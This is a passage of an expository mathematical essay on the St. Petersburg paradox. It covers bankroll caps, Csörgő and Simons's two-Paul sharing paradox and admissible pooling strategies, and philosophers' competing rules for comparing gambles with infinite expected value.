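Peter can ask for a larger p, but the price then rises steeply. To come out ahead with probability 99 per cent, he must charge more than those 131,072 ducats, which is at least 128 ducats per game instead of Feller's 10. Q(p) also depends more strongly on γ when p is large, so the price per game can change considerably between one power of 2 and the next. Csörgő and Simons planned to include graphs and tables in their unfinished monograph to help with the bargaining. For any p below 1, Peter's expected loss remains infinite.

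That last point assumes that Peter can pay any amount, which no real banker can. If his funds are limited, the game has a finite expectation. Kevei recounts that Cramer capped the payoff at 2^k ducats because he thought a larger win would make an ordinary man no happier. The first k payoffs each contribute 1 ducat to the expectation, and all the longer runs of tails together contribute 1 more, so the capped game is worth k + 1 ducats. The same calculation applies when the cap is the most Peter can pay. If that is 2^20 ducats, a little over a million, one game is worth 21 ducats.

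Peter's limited funds do not change how often he comes out ahead in a series, because he collects the price in advance and is behind whenever Paul's winnings exceed it, even if he cannot pay them in full. But they do limit what Paul gets when he is ahead. Suppose Peter owns 2^20 ducats apart from the fees and sells 2^20 games at the median price of about 22.6 ducats each. Paul still comes out ahead in half of such series, but never by more than 1 ducat per game, because Peter has nothing more to pay with. In about a fifth of them, Paul's winnings do not reach Feller's price, and he loses more than 2.58 ducats per game. Averaged over all series, his gains are therefore at most 0.5 ducats per game and his losses at least 0.53, so the bargain is bad for him despite the equal chances. A price based only on the chance of winning does not account for how much each side wins.

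Nicolaus Bernoulli wanted a price that made the game "equal and fair", and Csörgő and Simons separated the two demands. "There is no equity", they wrote in 2006, "but fairness is still possible". The players cannot have equal positions, since one has a bounded gain and the other an unbounded one. They can still agree on a probability of winning, knowing what it implies, and the merging theorem then gives the corresponding price.

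This rule makes fairness a matter of consent, and it excludes very little. Every price corresponds to some chance of winning, even for a single game, where no limit theorem is needed. If someone thinks Bernoulli's forty ducats is too much for one game, the rule gives the exact odds at that price but no argument for a lower one.

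## Sharing winnings and comparing infinite expectations

Csörgő and Kevei point out that Peter's total payout has the same distribution whether one Paul plays n games or n Pauls play one game each, so it makes no difference to him. But the n Pauls can choose how to divide that total. Csörgő and Simons found in 2002 that two Pauls both improve their prospects by agreeing before play to split their total winnings evenly.

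### The two-Paul paradox

Suppose two players play one game each and win X1 and X2 ducats. If they split the total equally, each receives (X1 + X2)/2, which exceeds 2 unless both win exactly 2. A player who shares therefore has a 3/4 chance of receiving more than 2 ducats, compared with 1/2 for a player who doesn't.

| Amount in ducats | Chance that a single win exceeds it | Chance that half the total exceeds it |
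|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 7/16 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 15/64 |

The pattern continues for larger amounts. When the amount is a large power of 2, half the total is almost twice as likely as a single win to exceed it. This advantage shrinks to zero before the next power of 2, but it never becomes a disadvantage. Half the total is therefore stochastically larger than a single win, meaning that for every amount x it is at least as likely to exceed x.

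If the game had a finite expectation, splitting could not make each player's winnings stochastically larger. Each player's expectation would stay the same, and one quantity cannot be stochastically larger than another with the same finite expectation unless their distributions are identical. A cautious player might still prefer to split because it reduces the spread. In the St. Petersburg game, anyone who prefers more ducats to fewer has a reason to split, whatever his attitude to risk.

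Csörgő and Simons derived the result from an identity: X1 + X2 has the same distribution as

2X1 + (X2 if X2 ≤ X1, otherwise 0).

We can check it case by case. For whole numbers k ≤ j, one player wins 2^(j+1) ducats and the other wins 2^k with probability 2 · 1/2^(j+1) · 1/2^k = 1/2^j · 1/2^k. Their total is 2 · 2^j + 2^k. The second expression has the same value when X1 = 2^j and X2 = 2^k, which happens with the same probability. In the remaining case, a tie, both players win 2^j with probability 1/4^j, for a total of 2 · 2^j. This matches the case in which X1 = 2^j and X2 is larger.

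Half the total is therefore distributed like X1 plus a bonus, which is X2/2 if X2 ≤ X1 and zero otherwise. Given that X2 = 2^k, the chance that X1 is at least as large is 2/2^k, so whatever k is, each player's expected gain from sharing is 1/2 · 2^k · 2/2^k = 1 ducat.

A cap on the payoffs removes the effect. Suppose Peter pays at most 1,024 ducats per game, so that one game has an expectation of 11 ducats with or without sharing. A player who doesn't share wins the full 1,024 with probability 1/512, whereas with sharing, each player's share exceeds 768 ducats only if both win the maximum, which has a probability of 1 in 262,144. This lower chance of a large payoff exactly offsets the better chances of exceeding smaller amounts. The uncapped game has no maximum payoff, so this offsetting loss doesn't occur.

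### Measuring the difference between two infinite expectations

The ordinary difference between the two expectations is ∞ − ∞, which has no value. Csörgő and Simons instead compare two random amounts U and V by the integral

E[U, V] = ∫ ( P(U > x) − P(V > x) ) dx,

taken over all amounts x. If U and V have finite expectations, this comparison integral equals E(U) − E(V), but it can also be finite when both expectations are infinite. They credit the original ideas to Fréchet and Hoeffding. For half the total against a single win, the integral is 1, in agreement with the expected bonus. It is 2 for four players who share equally, 3 for eight, and k for 2^k players.

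When three players share equally, the value of sharing is undefined rather than between 1 and 2. Their average is at most 2 ducats with probability 1/8, against 1/2 for a single win, so sharing looks better at small amounts. But their average is below 8 ducats with probability 0.762, against 0.75 for a single win. The two distribution functions cross infinitely often, and the positive and negative parts of the integral of their difference are both infinite.

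The reason becomes clear if we cap the payments at b ducats and let b grow. The expectation of a single win capped at b is

1 + Log b − δ(b),

where δ(b) is a small correction. It is zero when b is a power of 2, never exceeds 0.0861, and repeats its values each time b doubles. Now suppose a player receives a fraction w of a win. Capping wX at b is the same as capping X at b/w and then multiplying by w, so the capped expectation is w(1 + Log b + Log(1/w) − δ(b/w)). When a player holds several such fractions with weights w_1, …, w_n that add to 1, the capped expectations can simply be added, with an error that tends to zero, because two huge wins rarely occur together. Subtracting the capped expectation of a single win leaves

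H + δ(b) − ( w_1 δ(b/w_1) + … + w_n δ(b/w_n) ),

where H = w_1 Log(1/w_1) + … + w_n Log(1/w_n) is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

For equal thirds, this is Log 3 + δ(b) − δ(3b). It is 1½ when b is a power of 2 and 1⅔ when b is 4/3 times a power of 2, and it keeps moving between these values as b grows. Csörgő and Simons concluded that there seems to be no rational justification for three players to share equally.

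They can do better with unequal weights. Each player keeps half of his own win and gives a quarter to each of the others, so player 1 ends up with X1/2 + X2/4 + X3/4. Since all three weights are powers of 2, δ(b/w) = δ(b), so the corrections cancel and the integral converges to H = 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 2 = 1½ ducats. This is equivalent to two rounds of even splitting. The average of X2 and X3 is worth one ducat more than a single win, and player 1 receives half of it, which adds half a ducat to the one ducat from the first split.

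### Which pools add value

A pooling strategy is a set of non-negative weights, adding to 1, that n players fix before play. The weights rotate among the players, so each receives the same mixture of large and small shares and every ducat is paid out. The added value is the comparison integral of a player's pooled winnings against a single win. A strategy is admissible if each weight is either zero or an integer power of 2.

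Csörgő and Simons proved in 2006 that the added value exists exactly when the strategy is admissible, and that it then equals the entropy. Other weights fail because, in the formula with the cap, the graph of δ(b) has a corner at each power of 2, and the integral can converge only if the other terms cancel these corners. Only terms whose weights are powers of 2 have corners in the right places, and they cancel the corners completely only if those weights add up to 1, so there can be no other positive weights. They also proved that admissible winnings are always distributed like a single win plus a non-negative bonus, as in the case of two players.

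The best admissible strategy uses the powers of 2 closest to 1/n. For five players, the weights are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the added value is 2¼ ducats. When a sixth player joins, one of the quarters splits into two eighths. The best added value for n players is Log n − δ(n), so they fall short of Log n by less than a tenth of a ducat when n is not a power of 2.

The extra value of a share in an n-player pool is almost Feller's price per game, Log n. Feller's argument needed a large number of games, but Csörgő and Simons could argue from expectations alone that the fee per game should vary with the number of games, even for small n. Although nobody can say what a single game is worth, a share in a five-player pool is worth 2¼ ducats more.

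The theory of large pools is also simpler than that of ordinary averages. For any sequence of admissible strategies whose largest weight tends to zero, a player's pooled winnings minus the entropy converge in distribution to Martin-Löf's limit W, without restricting n to powers of 2. This works because a win multiplied by a power of 2 is still a power of 2.

Equal shares are admissible for 1,024 players. If each pays 10 ducats, a player has roughly a 79 per cent chance of profiting from the pool, compared with 12.5 per cent if he plays alone at the same price.

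In 2005, Csörgő and Simons proved a weak law for all pooling strategies, admissible or not. If the entropy of the weights grows without limit, a player's pooled winnings divided by that entropy tend to 1 in probability. Feller's law is the case of equal weights, whose entropy is Log n. They also extended the law to random weights.

### Biased coins

Kevei's *Generalized n-Paul paradox* studies the same question for a biased coin with tail parameter 1. Admissible weights are zero or powers of q, the chance of tails. The added value is p/q times the entropy, with logarithms to base 1/q.

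Most coins allow no useful pool, because powers of q must add up to 1. If q is rational, this is possible only for q = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With a coin that lands heads one time in three, q is 2/3, so the players have no admissible alternative to playing alone. Some irrational values also work. If q is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618, then q + q² = 1, and two players can divide each win in these proportions and each gain about 0.85 ducats.

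For two players, an admissible strategy still makes the winnings stochastically larger, but for three or more this can fail. Take q = 1/3, so that the payoffs are 3, 9, 27 and so on, and let three players share equally. Sharing adds 2 ducats of value for each player, but it also raises the probability of receiving less than 9 ducats from 0.667 to 0.691. A player who mainly wants at least 9 ducats should therefore decline to share. With a fair coin, an admissible pool is preferable because it gives each player at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, whereas here the preference depends on accepting the integral as a measure of value.

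### Gains that cancel

Sharing changes player 1's winnings by (X2 − X1)/2 and player 2's by (X1 − X2)/2. These changes sum to zero in every outcome, yet each player seems to gain one ducat. Csörgő and Simons called this paradoxical but insisted that the benefit is genuine and that "in no way is this 'sleight of hand'".

Their theorem has a consequence for theories of rational choice, though this is an inference from their work. Suppose we assign values to gambles, and these values can be added and subtracted even when expectations are infinite. If value depends only on the distribution, X1 and X2 have the same value. If values are also additive, half the total is worth half the value of X1 plus half the value of X2, which equals the value of X1. But half the total is stochastically larger than X1, so it should be worth more. We therefore have to give up one of these assumptions. Assigning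 the value ∞ to everything does not help, because half the total then ranks no higher than a single win.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane had published a closely related argument in 2009, proving that, given some plausible assumptions, it is contradictory to treat all gambles with the same distribution alike. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham discusses a variant of one of their examples, in which Paul plays a St. Petersburg game and a further toss decides whether he gets double his win or nothing. With the payoffs used here, he receives nothing with probability 1/2, 4 ducats with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The original game has the same chances of 4, 8 and all larger wins, but it pays 2 ducats where the new bet pays nothing. It is therefore stochastically larger, by one ducat on the comparison integral, so Paul should refuse a fair bet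 of double or nothing.

Suppose a second bet pays double on the other side of the extra coin. Together, the two bets pay exactly twice as much as the original game in every outcome, so the game is their average, yet it is worth a ducat more than either bet. In the two-Paul paradox, too, an average is better than each of the things averaged. Neither example requires comparing the game with a sure sum of money.

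Meacham says that Seidenfeld and his colleagues take such results as grounds for giving up the principles that an option's value depends only on its distribution and that a stochastically larger option is better. Meacham would rather restrict additivity to finite cases. If two options give the same chances of the same utilities, it is hard to see why it would be rational for someone who cares only about those utilities to choose one over the other. Meacham also argues that one premise of the 2009 proof is false.

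Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory of 2008 compares two options by taking the difference between their payoffs in each state of the world, multiplying it by the probability of that state and adding the results. Colyvan's example is the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game after every sequence of tosses. Both games have infinite expectations, but the Petrograd game's expectation relative to the St. Petersburg game is 1, so the theory correctly ranks it higher.

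For the two Pauls, relative expectation is undefined. Player 1's expected change from sharing is plus infinity if he knows only his own win, however large, and minus infinity if he knows only the other player's win. The sum over all pairs of outcomes therefore has infinite positive and negative parts. This application is an inference, but Meacham makes the same complaint about games played with different coins. If one game is better than another when both use the same tosses, it should still be better when each has its own coin, but the theory then cannot rank them. Colyvan and Alan Hájek suggested matching states that have equal probabilities. Meacham replies that a tiny bias in one coin would make the matching impossible, although it should hardly affect the choice.

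In 2016, Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne extended relative expectation by combining it with Easwaran's weak expectations and by allowing a range of values where no single value exists. Weak expectation does not settle the two-Paul case, because the average of many independent copies of (X2 − X1)/2 does not converge in probability. They also rejected the two principles that Meacham defends, so they could consistently deny that sharing is an improvement. A player who agreed would have to explain why he is indifferent to an arrangement that never lowers his chance of exceeding any amount and often raises it.

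Meacham's own theory also takes differences between payoffs but pairs them differently. It ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares those at the same point in the ranking, regardless of which coin produced them. The theory and the comparison integral both measure the area between the same two curves, but they slice it in different directions. Meacham does not derive the theory from Csörgő and Simons, but it gives the same answer for their two players, a gain of one ducat each.

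The two approaches may give different results for equal thirds. Meacham considers a game whose capped value keeps moving between 1 and 2 as the cut-off grows, and ranks it above nothing because that value stays positive. Similar reasoning would favour equal sharing among three players, since the capped difference stays between about 1½ and 1⅔. This conclusion does not follow automatically, because Meacham's rule applies the cut-off differently and has a further condition on the tails. Still, the lack of a definite added value is a weaker objection to equal thirds than Csörgő and Simons suggest.

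Treating the added ducat as an amount worth paying can leave the players jointly worse off. Suppose an organiser charges each of the two players 0.9 ducats for the right to share. By the comparison integral, each still gains 0.1 ducats, so both should accept. Together they have 1.8 ducats less than if they had played alone, whatever the coins do. Someone who values options by this integral can reply that neither player is certain to lose, and that each decides only for himself. But stochastic dominance no longer supports the deal, because with probability 1/4 both players win 2 ducats and each is left with 1.1, less than the smallest amount he could have won alone. Dominance justifies sharing for free, but justifying the payment requires the stronger assumption that the integral measures what the change is worth.
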